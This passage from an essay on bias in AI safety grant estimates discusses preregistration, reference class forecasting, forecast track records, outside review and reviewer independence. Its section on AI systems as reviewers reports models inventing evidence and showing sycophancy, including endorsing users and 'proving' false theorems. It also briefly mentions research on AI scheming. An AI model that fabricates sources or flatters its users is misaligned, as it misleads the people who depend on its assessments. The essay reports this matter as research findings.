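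But other changes around 2000 could also have contributed, and Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show that registration caused the drop. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. The trials had also changed what they measured, though this doesn't seem to explain much of the drop. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures like blood pressure, weight or artery width, which are easier to shift than deaths, while most later trials counted deaths, heart attacks or similar events. But going by Kaplan and Irvin's list, about 7 of the 14 early trials that counted such events found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

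The timing of registration is a further complication, because some of the later trials may have registered when they were well under way. Eighteen of the 25 had started before 2000, and the study required only that they register before publication. A director has the same problem if she writes down her prediction after the first graduates have found jobs.

In psychology, some journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles. The results supported that hypothesis in 44 percent of the registered reports and 96 percent of the ordinary articles. The difference reflects both the fixed plan and the journal's promise to publish, because ordinary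 journals may never publish the failures. Researchers may also choose registered reports for claims they doubt.

Recording a plan without that promise may achieve much less. Another team matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered, and just under 70 percent of the results were positive in each group. The preregistered studies had larger samples, though, with a median of 216 participants against 116. Researchers had chosen whether to preregister, so this comparison isn't decisive either. Still, it suggests the director's funder should agree in advance to publish the outcome whatever it is, not just ask her to file a prediction.

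### Starting from how similar projects turned out

Writing an estimate down doesn't remove the optimism already in it, so some planners try to correct the estimate first. One method, reference class forecasting, was designed to counter the planning fallacy. Planners collect similar past projects, see how far each one's outcome differed from its forecast, and place the new project within that range. If earlier courses typically placed half as many graduates as they had predicted, the director's 12 becomes 6. If she wants a figure she has an 80 percent chance of reaching, she multiplies 12 by the fraction of their forecasts that 80 percent of earlier courses reached.

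Britain made the method compulsory for large public works in 2003. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, found that the average cost overrun fell from 38 percent to 5 percent after the change. British projects also beat their target rate for finishing within budget by 12 percent, while American projects, which did not use the method, missed theirs by 17 percent.

A larger budget reduces a project's overrun without making the project cheaper. If a railway costs £138 million, the overrun is 38 percent on a budget of £100 million and 5 percent on a budget of £131 million. The second budget is still the better forecast, so it is more useful to someone deciding whether to build the railway. But some critics think that generous budgets encourage people to spend more, and that planners may become more optimistic once they know somebody will adjust their figures.

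The baseline for the comparison over time is also weak. The government no longer held records of the older projects, so Park took the 38 percent from a Treasury review of large public procurement. The American comparison helps rule out changes that affected both countries, such as better construction techniques, but not changes that happened only in Britain.

Experts disagree about whether the method can correct dishonest forecasts as well as hopeful ones. Flyvbjerg, who introduced it to urban planning, expected little from it when promoters deliberately understate costs. Kahneman told Park that it should work in those cases too if an independent agency does the check, because it starts from recorded outcomes rather than the promoter's figures.

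The rule has not prevented every large overrun. The British government launched its plans for the High Speed 2 railway in 2011, eight years after the method became compulsory. *HS2 reveals the pervasiveness of optimism bias in government decision making* (Moran and Shreedhar, 2024) reports that the first estimate was £50 billion and that it had reached £106 billion by 2020. One overrun doesn't show that the method fails on average, but planners have few good comparisons for such an unusual project, and the same is true of many safety projects.

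*Reference class forecasting*, a 2025 review of 61 articles by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, describes several direct tests in which the method beat conventional forecasts, including one on 420 Turkish building projects. A study of transport projects in Iceland found no clear reason to adopt it, perhaps because forecasts there were already fairly accurate. The review also reports that researchers still disagree about whether bias or the complexity of projects causes most overruns. A funder can use the method without settling this, because it corrects for the usual size of the error whatever the cause.

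In AI safety, reference classes are available for some inputs, such as how late research projects finish or how many trainees stay in the field. The director would still choose the class, and she could pick famous fellowships instead of short courses for programmers. A funder could reduce this problem by choosing the class before reading the application. There is no reference class for the share of the risk that a year of research removes, because no one has recorded even one such outcome.

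A premortem needs no past data. The team imagines that the project has already failed, and each member writes down why. This reverses the one-sided memory search that Kunda described. The director might realise that her best graduates could take better-paid jobs outside safety. Experiments on the technique have mostly measured how many reasons people think of or how much confidence they lose, not whether their new estimates are more accurate. If someone's estimate was already too pessimistic, a premortem would presumably make it less accurate. The reasons are most useful if the team turns them into predictions, such as a 40 percent chance that at least ten graduates leave the field within two years.

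### Why an impression is no substitute

If the director writes nothing down, she may misjudge whether the course worked. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial in which experienced programmers misjudged their own speed. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, had sixteen programmers list 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. The programmers forecast that AI would cut the time by 24 percent, but they took 19 percent longer with AI than without it. Afterwards, they still thought it had made them faster.

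The study shows that people's impressions can still agree with a forecast that the measurements contradict, though it doesn't show that they wanted AI to help, and it didn't test whether they remembered their forecasts. These people were judging work they had just done themselves, in tasks averaging two hours. The director has to judge events spread over two years, mostly in other people's lives, so her impression is unlikely to be more accurate.

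The result applies to the tools of early 2025. METR (2026) repeated the experiment starting in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers from the first study worked an estimated 18 percent faster with AI, with a plausible range from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. The 47 new recruits worked an estimated 4 percent faster, with a range from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower.

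METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Between 30 and 50 percent of the programmers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Others refused to take part, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the refusals. An organisation that records predictions for only some of its projects can mislead itself in the same way, however carefully it scores those predictions.

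In a later survey, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had increased the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, which METR suggests is because they had the earlier gap between impressions and measurements in mind. If so, published records can make people more cautious, although staff might also prefer answers that fit their employer's best-known finding.

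### Grantmakers who scored themselves

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a major funder of AI safety work. According to its *Internal Forecasts*, staff began recording numerical forecasts in early 2016, partly to make explicit predictions that were already influencing their decisions. A typical forecast might give a 70 percent chance that a grantee will hire two researchers within a year.

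*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reported that staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022 and had scored 743 of them as true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25, so the staff did only modestly better than that.

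Their percentages were mostly sensible. Events they thought about 60 percent likely happened roughly 60 percent of the time. They were worse at telling apart what would happen from what wouldn't, possibly because they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. Their clearest failure was in predictions made with more than 90 percent confidence, of which only slightly more than half came true. There were just eight of these, so presumably about three failed. If each had a 90 percent chance of coming true, three or more would fail only about 4 percent of the time, so bad luck is a poor but possible explanation.

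Another 487 predictions were overdue for scoring, more than a third of those that had come due. People usually scored their own predictions, and a reader on the forum wondered whether some had stated high confidence to help a grant get approved. Prieto gives one overall score for causes as different as vaccines and hen welfare, so it isn't clear how accurate the predictions about AI safety grants were.

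GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 198 forecasts that had come due, out of 660 made between 2021 and 2023. Events that staff thought likely happened slightly less often than they expected, and events they thought unlikely happened slightly more often. Staff who were a little too sure of themselves about good and bad news alike would produce this pattern, but wishful thinking wouldn't necessarily do so. To look for wishful thinking, a funder would have to mark each predicted event in advance as welcome or unwelcome, and then check whether the welcome events in particular happened less often than predicted.

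GiveWell found that its staff and the organisations it works with were often optimistic about timelines. Some predictions were about GiveWell's own later analyses. In January 2022, for example, staff gave a 60 percent chance that by April 2023 they would still rate a water programme at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. They didn't update the analysis in time because they lacked new data. Even if they had updated it, the same people would have produced both the forecast and the result.

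Comparable records from AI safety organisations about their own programmes are hard to find. The director could start one by writing a dozen predictions, which takes less time than building a spreadsheet.

### When nobody can observe the benefit

A sceptic might reply that all this leaves out the only outcome that matters, which is whether the work prevents a catastrophe. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* (2016), Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser had already separated grants with fairly tangible near-term results from work that relies on speculative forecasts. He later tried to learn from old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead, but found this difficult, partly because people had often stated them too vaguely to score (*How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, 2019).

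Even a precisely worded estimate of catastrophic risk is hard to score. Suppose one analyst puts the risk over ten years at 5 percent and another puts it at 10 percent. If no catastrophe occurs, the first analyst gave that outcome a 95 percent chance and the second gave it 90 percent, so ten safe years favour the first by a ratio of only 1.06 to 1. An estimate of a project's effect is far harder to score. The $10 million project in the first section lowered a 5 percent risk by one ten-thousandth of itself. To detect that reliably, a researcher would need to observe about 30 billion worlds with the project and 30 billion without it.

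The sceptic is therefore right about the final figure, but the director can still check some of her inputs against results. If half as many graduates enter the field as she predicted, the course's benefit is half what she claimed, whatever the risk of catastrophe. Other safety projects can also be checked by intermediate measures, such as whether a company adopts a test for dangerous abilities or whether researchers outside the team use its method.

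These measures can mislead once someone's funding depends on them. The director could fill next year's course with people who already have offers of safety jobs. Twelve graduates might then be working in the field two years later, as she first predicted. But if only one of them needed the course, it would have cost $300,000 per additional researcher, making it worse value than the course she closed. She could also steer graduates toward any job with "safety" in the title, including jobs that mainly help a company release its products sooner.

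Some intermediate measures depend on the judgement of people who already like the project. Prieto's examples of the funder's predictions include an 80 percent chance that it would want to renew a grant and a 75 percent chance that an expert it trusted would rate the work "very good". If the funder and the expert share hopes for the project, both predictions can come true even if it achieves nothing. Counting jobs is a cruder measure, but a hopeful person is less likely to get it wrong.

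The director should also write down the guesses that no one will ever score. Suppose she records that a year of research removes one ten-millionth of the risk, and the number of graduates in the field is then half what she predicted. If she raises the figure to one five-millionth in her next application, her estimate of the total benefit stays the same, and a funder with both documents can ask what she learned about the risk in the meantime.

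## Outside review

Outside review gives the estimate to people who gain nothing from its conclusion. A funder who asks the director why she doubled a guess is reviewing her estimate, but may have paid for last year's course and hope it looks good too. Outside reviewers also need to know the subject, have the spreadsheet and the data behind it, and be free to publish what they find. An accountant with no ties to AI could find a broken formula in the director's spreadsheet, but couldn't judge whether her graduates' research matters. A safety researcher who sees only the director's final report can't tell which figures she tried and dropped. If the director can veto publication, a bad result may never appear.

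### Who is left to review safety work

The people who know most about AI safety are rarely independent of it. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field that depends on a small circle of donors, many with ties to effective altruism. Since January 2024, Coefficient Giving alone has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI. It is also Transformer's main funder, so even this criticism comes from inside the field's funding network. METR has hired people from AI companies and from Coefficient Giving. Researchers in London and the San Francisco area often share offices, friends and homes.

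People who spoke to Transformer thought the field generally handled these ties in good faith. But honest reviewers can still make the same mistake. The article quotes a paper on "scheming" (AI systems secretly pursuing their own goals), which warns that a small, overlapping group of authors may read too much into signs of rogue behaviour.

Zhang proposed in 2021 that effective altruists jointly pay for outside assessments of their main organisations and give the critics social support. He listed more than a dozen organisations to assess but left out Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), because nearly everyone in the movement depended on its money and he didn't think an independent critique was realistic. His proposal would stop an organisation from choosing and paying its own reviewer, but a consultant who lives on such contracts would still depend on the movement for more work.

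Researchers inside AI companies have access that outsiders lack, but they may not be free to publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff closely reviewed papers and commented mostly on how the work would look. The employee said researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get cleared. This is an anonymous account of one company, but if it is typical, the public evidence makes AI look safer than it is, and outsiders who rely on it will undervalue safety work.

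Academic peer review is the obvious alternative, but much of the field skips it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. The AI professor David Krueger found that researchers outside universities had other reasons for skipping it, including that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Peer review can also miss biases, as it did with the small ones in the medical-device estimate.

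### Four forms of review

In an independent recalculation, the reviewer starts from the raw records instead of the finished spreadsheet, builds a separate model, and traces any difference between the two results to particular inputs. In July 2022, three researchers did this for GiveWell's estimate of deworming, which treats children for parasitic worms. GiveWell had assumed that the treatment raised people's incomes by a constant amount for 40 years. In the Happier Lives Institute's *Deworming and decay*, the researchers went back to the main study and calculated that the benefit shrank by about 12 percent a year, which cut the total by 60 percent.

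GiveWell accepted the criticism but made a much smaller correction. Cohen, in *GiveWell’s updated estimate of deworming and decay*, explains that GiveWell already distrusted the study's large effects and had discounted them heavily. After separate discounts for each survey, the rise in income was about 1.6 percent after 10 years, 1.5 percent after 15 and 1.3 percent after 20, a much gentler decline than in the raw data. With this decline, the lifetime benefit was 0.093 on GiveWell's scale, compared with 0.115 without it. Cohen gave each version half the weight:

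0.5 × 0.115 + 0.5 × 0.093 = 0.104

This is about 10 percent below the old figure. The Happier Lives Institute, the outside reviewer, agreed that GiveWell's higher starting value was reasonable and lowered its own claimed reduction from 60–70 percent to 10–30 percent. But GiveWell, the organisation under review, chose the half-and-half weighting, which was highly subjective by Cohen's own account.

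The reviewers weren't neutral either, because they belong to a rival charity evaluator. Giving What We Can considered that evaluator alongside GiveWell in *Our 2025 evaluations of evaluators* and decided not to rely on it yet. A rival has a motive to find mistakes, but that matters less when anyone can check the calculation.

A reviewer can also judge the method before seeing the conclusion. The director would explain how she plans to compare her graduates with applicants who narrowly missed a place, without revealing how many found safety jobs. The reviewer would write down any objections before seeing the results. For inputs nobody can measure, the reviewer would write down a figure before seeing hers, so that hers doesn't become the starting point. This works less well in a small field, where the reviewer may recognise the course and have heard how it went. Reviewers can also guess roughly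 what the estimate in a grant application will conclude.

Paying for criticism, usually through a prize, gives outsiders a reason to look for mistakes. The organisation publishes its model, says what kind of criticism it wants, and pays for the best entries. It normally picks the judges too, and they may prefer criticism that is clever but easy for the organisation to accept.

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a test together. Suppose the director thinks a third of her graduates in safety jobs are there because of the course, and a critic thinks only a tenth are. They agree to follow up the rejected applicants, write down how far each possible result would change their minds, and have someone else collect the data. They publish the results whatever they are. Neither can then dismiss the method because they dislike the result. They probably couldn't agree on a test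 of how much the graduates' research reduces risk.

### What the criticism contests changed

GiveWell's Change Our Mind Contest in 2022 received 49 entries, from which a staff member extracted 100 separate suggestions. GiveWell awarded about $120,000 in total, including $20,000 to the Happier Lives Institute for the deworming critique that had inspired the contest. GiveWell estimated that this critique would have influenced $2 million to $8 million of funding.

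The contest entries had smaller effects. One joint winner criticised the estimate for a water-chlorination programme, and GiveWell expected to change that estimate by roughly 5 to 10 percent. GiveWell thought the entries might move some money between programmes but probably wouldn't add or remove any recommended charity. Some entrants proposed things GiveWell was already doing, because they couldn't find the calculation or its label was unclear. For outside review to work, a published spreadsheet also has to be clear enough for outsiders to follow.

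The other joint winner, Noah Haber, argued that GiveWell was subject to the optimizer's curse. He wanted it to simulate the uncertainty in every input and rank programmes by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile of the results. A year later, GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* rejected this because staff had already discounted weak evidence and a second discount would go too far. GiveWell promised to publish ranges alongside its best guesses, but when a forum reader later asked where the overall ranges were, a GiveWell researcher admitted that they hadn't been added yet. GiveWell also accepts that it can't show its method is better than Haber's, because nobody observes the true values.

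A review by GiveWell's own staff seems to have led to more changes than the contest did. In 2023, staff spent two weeks on each of GiveWell's four top charities looking for ways GiveWell's research could be wrong, a practice called red teaming. About five people worked on each charity, with help from colleagues and one to four outside experts, according to *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024). *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming* estimates that red teaming led to about $37 million of grants in 2024 that GiveWell wouldn't otherwise have made, and prevented about $20 million of grants, out of a total of $340 million.

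Most of that came from comparing several sources on how many people die of each disease instead of trusting one. GiveWell had underestimated malaria in Chad and overestimated it in part of Nigeria. The staff had the access and knowledge that contest entrants lacked, and they could move money between charities without losing their jobs. But one of the four mistakes they identified was too little contact with outside experts. They spent 240 days at conferences and on site visits in 2024, up from 60 the year before, and GiveWell thinks this helped it avoid about $4 million in grants.

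The nearest equivalent in AI is the contest Open Philanthropy (2023) ran to find new arguments about when transformative AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. It offered $225,000 for six winning essays and received 135 entries. The winners included essays arguing that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years and that AI systems are unlikely to become deceptive by default (Schukraft, *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*).

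Some readers thought the funder had become less worried about AI, and one was upset. The organiser replied that the essays hadn't moved the judges' views much. The judges had asked for challenges to their own view, so they picked essays more sceptical than they were. Another reader complained that nobody could tell which arguments had persuaded the judges and which they had only found well put. The complaint is fair, because the announcement of the AI winners reports no revised probability or changed grant, whereas GiveWell tracked each of its 100 suggestions and estimated the effect of the main ones.

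### Sponsors and favourable conclusions

Medicine has much better evidence on what happens when reviewers or researchers depend on someone who wants a particular answer. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that combines the results of medical studies. They combined 75 studies that compared more than 8,000 trials by who funded them, and found that industry-sponsored studies were about a third more likely than others to reach favourable conclusions. Standard checks for bias, such as whether researchers assigned patients properly at random, didn't explain the difference.

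The closest comparison to safety estimates is *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention*, which examined 89 cost-effectiveness studies of drugs that lower cholesterol:

| Patients | Industry-sponsored studies with a neutral or unfavourable conclusion | Other studies |
|---|---|---|
| No heart disease yet | 0 of 24 | 11 of 19 |
| Already have heart disease | 0 of 30 | 2 of 16 |
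| All | 0 of 54 | 13 of 35 |

Almost all of the difference is among healthier patients. Nearly everyone agrees that statins are worth the money for people who already have heart disease, so a sponsor has little to gain by influencing those studies. For healthier people, whether they are worth the money depends more on the assumptions. AI safety estimates depend on assumptions far more than statin estimates do.

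Sponsorship may not have changed anyone's reasoning. A company may instead commission a study only when it expects a good result, or leave a bad result unpublished. Whichever happened, a favourable conclusion from a 55th sponsored study would be almost no evidence, like praise from the employee who would praise any programme. The study's data might still be useful.

The effect of industry funding also varies. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92 percent of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 percent of those with mixed funding. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* found no significant link between funding and results in trials of infant formula additives. In that study, 32 of 40 industry-sponsored trials were positive, compared with 7 of 11 with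 other funding, but eleven trials are too few to rule out a real difference. Safety organisations differ from drug companies, but one that assesses its own programme is both the sponsor and the author of the assessment.

### Whether outsiders are more accurate

None of this shows that an outsider's estimate is closer to the truth. The best-known attempt to compare the two groups is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records on questions that have since been answered) and 80 experts on various risks to humanity exchanged arguments and then gave final estimates. The student's post took its two figures for the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 from this tournament. The superforecasters gave 0.38 percent and the domain experts gave 3 percent, which was the largest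 disagreement in the tournament.

Schukraft announced a separate $75,000 prize for this tournament, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its view of AI. Open Philanthropy had not funded the tournament but had since recommended $6.3 million for the institute's later work.

One reason to trust the superforecasters is that they have less stake in AI being dangerous. People who think AI is dangerous are also more likely to become experts on its dangers, so selection alone could raise the experts' figure. But the superforecasters earned their records mostly on politics and economics over a year or two, and those records may be weak evidence of how well they can forecast a new technology over 80 years.

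The institute then tried adversarial collaboration and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). Eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading and debating. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 percent. Both groups looked for events before 2030 that would narrow the gap, but even the best one would close only a small part of it. They were much closer about the next 1,000 years, over which the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent. Much of the dispute was therefore about how fast the world can change, which is hard to settle with a test that takes a few years.

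By 2025, the institute could score the tournament's short-term forecasts. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. The superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts had given 8.6 percent. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across all subjects, though, the two groups were about equally accurate, and people who did well on short-term questions didn't consistently give higher or lower estimates of extinction risk. The results are a good reason not to defer to outsiders on how fast AI is improving, but they don't show that the experts' 3 percent estimate of extinction risk is the better one.

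Distance can remove a motive and add ignorance at the same time. Suppose the director inflates her estimate by a factor of 4.3, as in the earlier example, and her honest errors are typically a factor of 3. Suppose an outsider has no bias but is typically wrong by a factor of 10. (All these figures are invented.) On a log10 scale, bias and honest error combine like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

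| Estimate | Bias | Honest error | Total error | As a factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director | 0.63 | 0.5 | 0.81 | 6.4 |
| Outsider | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Average of the two, on the log scale | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 4.4 |

Although the director is biased, a funder who replaced her estimate with the outsider's would usually be further from the truth. Averaging the two estimates would be more accurate than using either alone, provided their honest errors are independent. Averaging estimates from five such outsiders with independent errors would also be more accurate than using the director's or a single outsider's, with a typical error of about a factor of 2.8, but their errors won't be independent if all five have read the same two articles about AI.

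An outsider is most useful for checking inputs that take little knowledge of AI to judge, such as whether the director's comparison group is fair. Knowledge of AI and independence both matter when judging the share of risk that a year of research removes, and a funder may need two people to get both.

### AI systems as reviewers

An AI reviewer is cheap, has been trained on a wide range of text, and has no friendships to risk by being harsh. GiveWell's *What We Learned from Using AI to Red Team Our Research* (2025) describes an experiment in six areas of its grantmaking. Staff used an AI system to summarise the academic literature, then gave a model this summary and GiveWell's own reports and instructed it to criticise the research. The model had to list 20 to 30 possible criticisms, check whether the reports already covered each one, judge how much each might change the estimate, and keep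 the best 15. Each review took about 75 minutes of staff time, most of it spent reading the output.

About 85 percent of the model's criticisms were unlikely to matter or misunderstood the research. Some included invented evidence, such as focus groups in Kenya and Malawi that never took place. The model also attached figures like "15-25%" to its criticisms without a sound basis. But it raised a few points that GiveWell staff hadn't considered, including whether better housing explains some of the fall in deaths credited to bed nets. It was most useful in areas they had studied least. By December 2025, staff had the impression that about 30 percent of the criticisms were relevant, though they hadn't tested this systematically.

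AI systems can be poor reviewers for a hopeful analyst because they tend to agree with their users, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. Participants also rated the flattering answers as better. A director who tries several models and keeps the one whose feedback seems most sensible may therefore pick the one that agrees with her most.

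Sycophancy also affects technical questions. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) altered mathematical statements to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best performer, still produced a "proof" 29 percent of the time. The researchers reduced the problem by changing how they ran and trained the models, but couldn't eliminate it.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported in *Ask don't tell* (2026) that models were more sycophantic when users stated a view than when they asked a question, and more so when users sounded certain. Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. So the director should ask what share of graduates from such courses stay in the field, rather than whether her estimate of 60 percent is reasonable, and she shouldn't say that the course is hers.

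A model told to attack an estimate and list 15 criticisms will produce 15 even if the estimate is good. The analyst could separately ask it for reasons the figure is too low, and plant a few mistakes in a copy of the spreadsheet to see how many it finds. If it misses three out of four planted mistakes, its failure to find others is weak evidence that there are none.

Splitting the work between several AI agents may also help. *GiveWell’s AI red-teaming limitations aren’t a model problem* (2026) describes a system in which some agents look for problems, another checks every citation, and others calculate the effect on GiveWell's spreadsheet and argue against the criticism. Its developer spent about $30 on a review of water chlorination and reported that 28 of 31 criticisms survived, with no invented evidence. But the system's own agents decided which criticisms survived, and the developer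 admitted they may have been too lenient. A reader pointed out that GiveWell had used a different company's model, so the new design might not explain the improvement. GiveWell replied that it had since built its own multi-agent system, which did better than its first attempt.

Someone still has to check an AI system's output, which the student apparently failed to do with the 0.75 percent figure. The system also may not be impartial about AI risk, since the company that trained it has a stake in what people believe about that risk.

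### How much review to buy

An outside review is worth paying for if it costs less than the chance that it changes the decision multiplied by the value of that change. Suppose a review has a 10 percent chance of changing a funder's decision, and the change would save half the grant. The review is then worth up to $2,500 for a $50,000 grant and up to $500,000 for a $10 million grant.

For the small project, a day or two of one person's time is enough:

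1. The director picks the three inputs that affect the answer most and sends the reviewer the records behind them, without her own figures or the result.
2. The reviewer, who doesn't work for her or want to, writes down a figure and a range for each.
3. She spends an hour or so with an AI system, asking neutral questions and looking for errors in both directions, and checks every source it gives.
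4. She sends the funder both sets of figures and explains any that differ by more than a factor of two.

For the $10 million grant, the funder should choose the reviewers, fix their pay in advance and guarantee in the contract that they can publish. At least one should know AI safety well, and another should have no career or friends in it. Someone who considered joining the field and decided against it would be a good candidate. Each should independently rebuild the estimate from the raw records before the reviewers compare answers, and should include any harm the project might do and what the money could achieve elsewhere. They should also review a few proposals the funder turned down, without knowing which ones those were.

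If the reviewers and the applicant still disagree, they should choose something they can observe within a year or two and write down how each possible result would affect the next payment. The funder can set aside part of the budget as prizes for outsiders who find mistakes, with the same prize whether a mistake makes the project look better or worse than it is. It should then publish the reviews, the applicant's replies and how much each criticism changed the estimate, including those that didn't change it at all.
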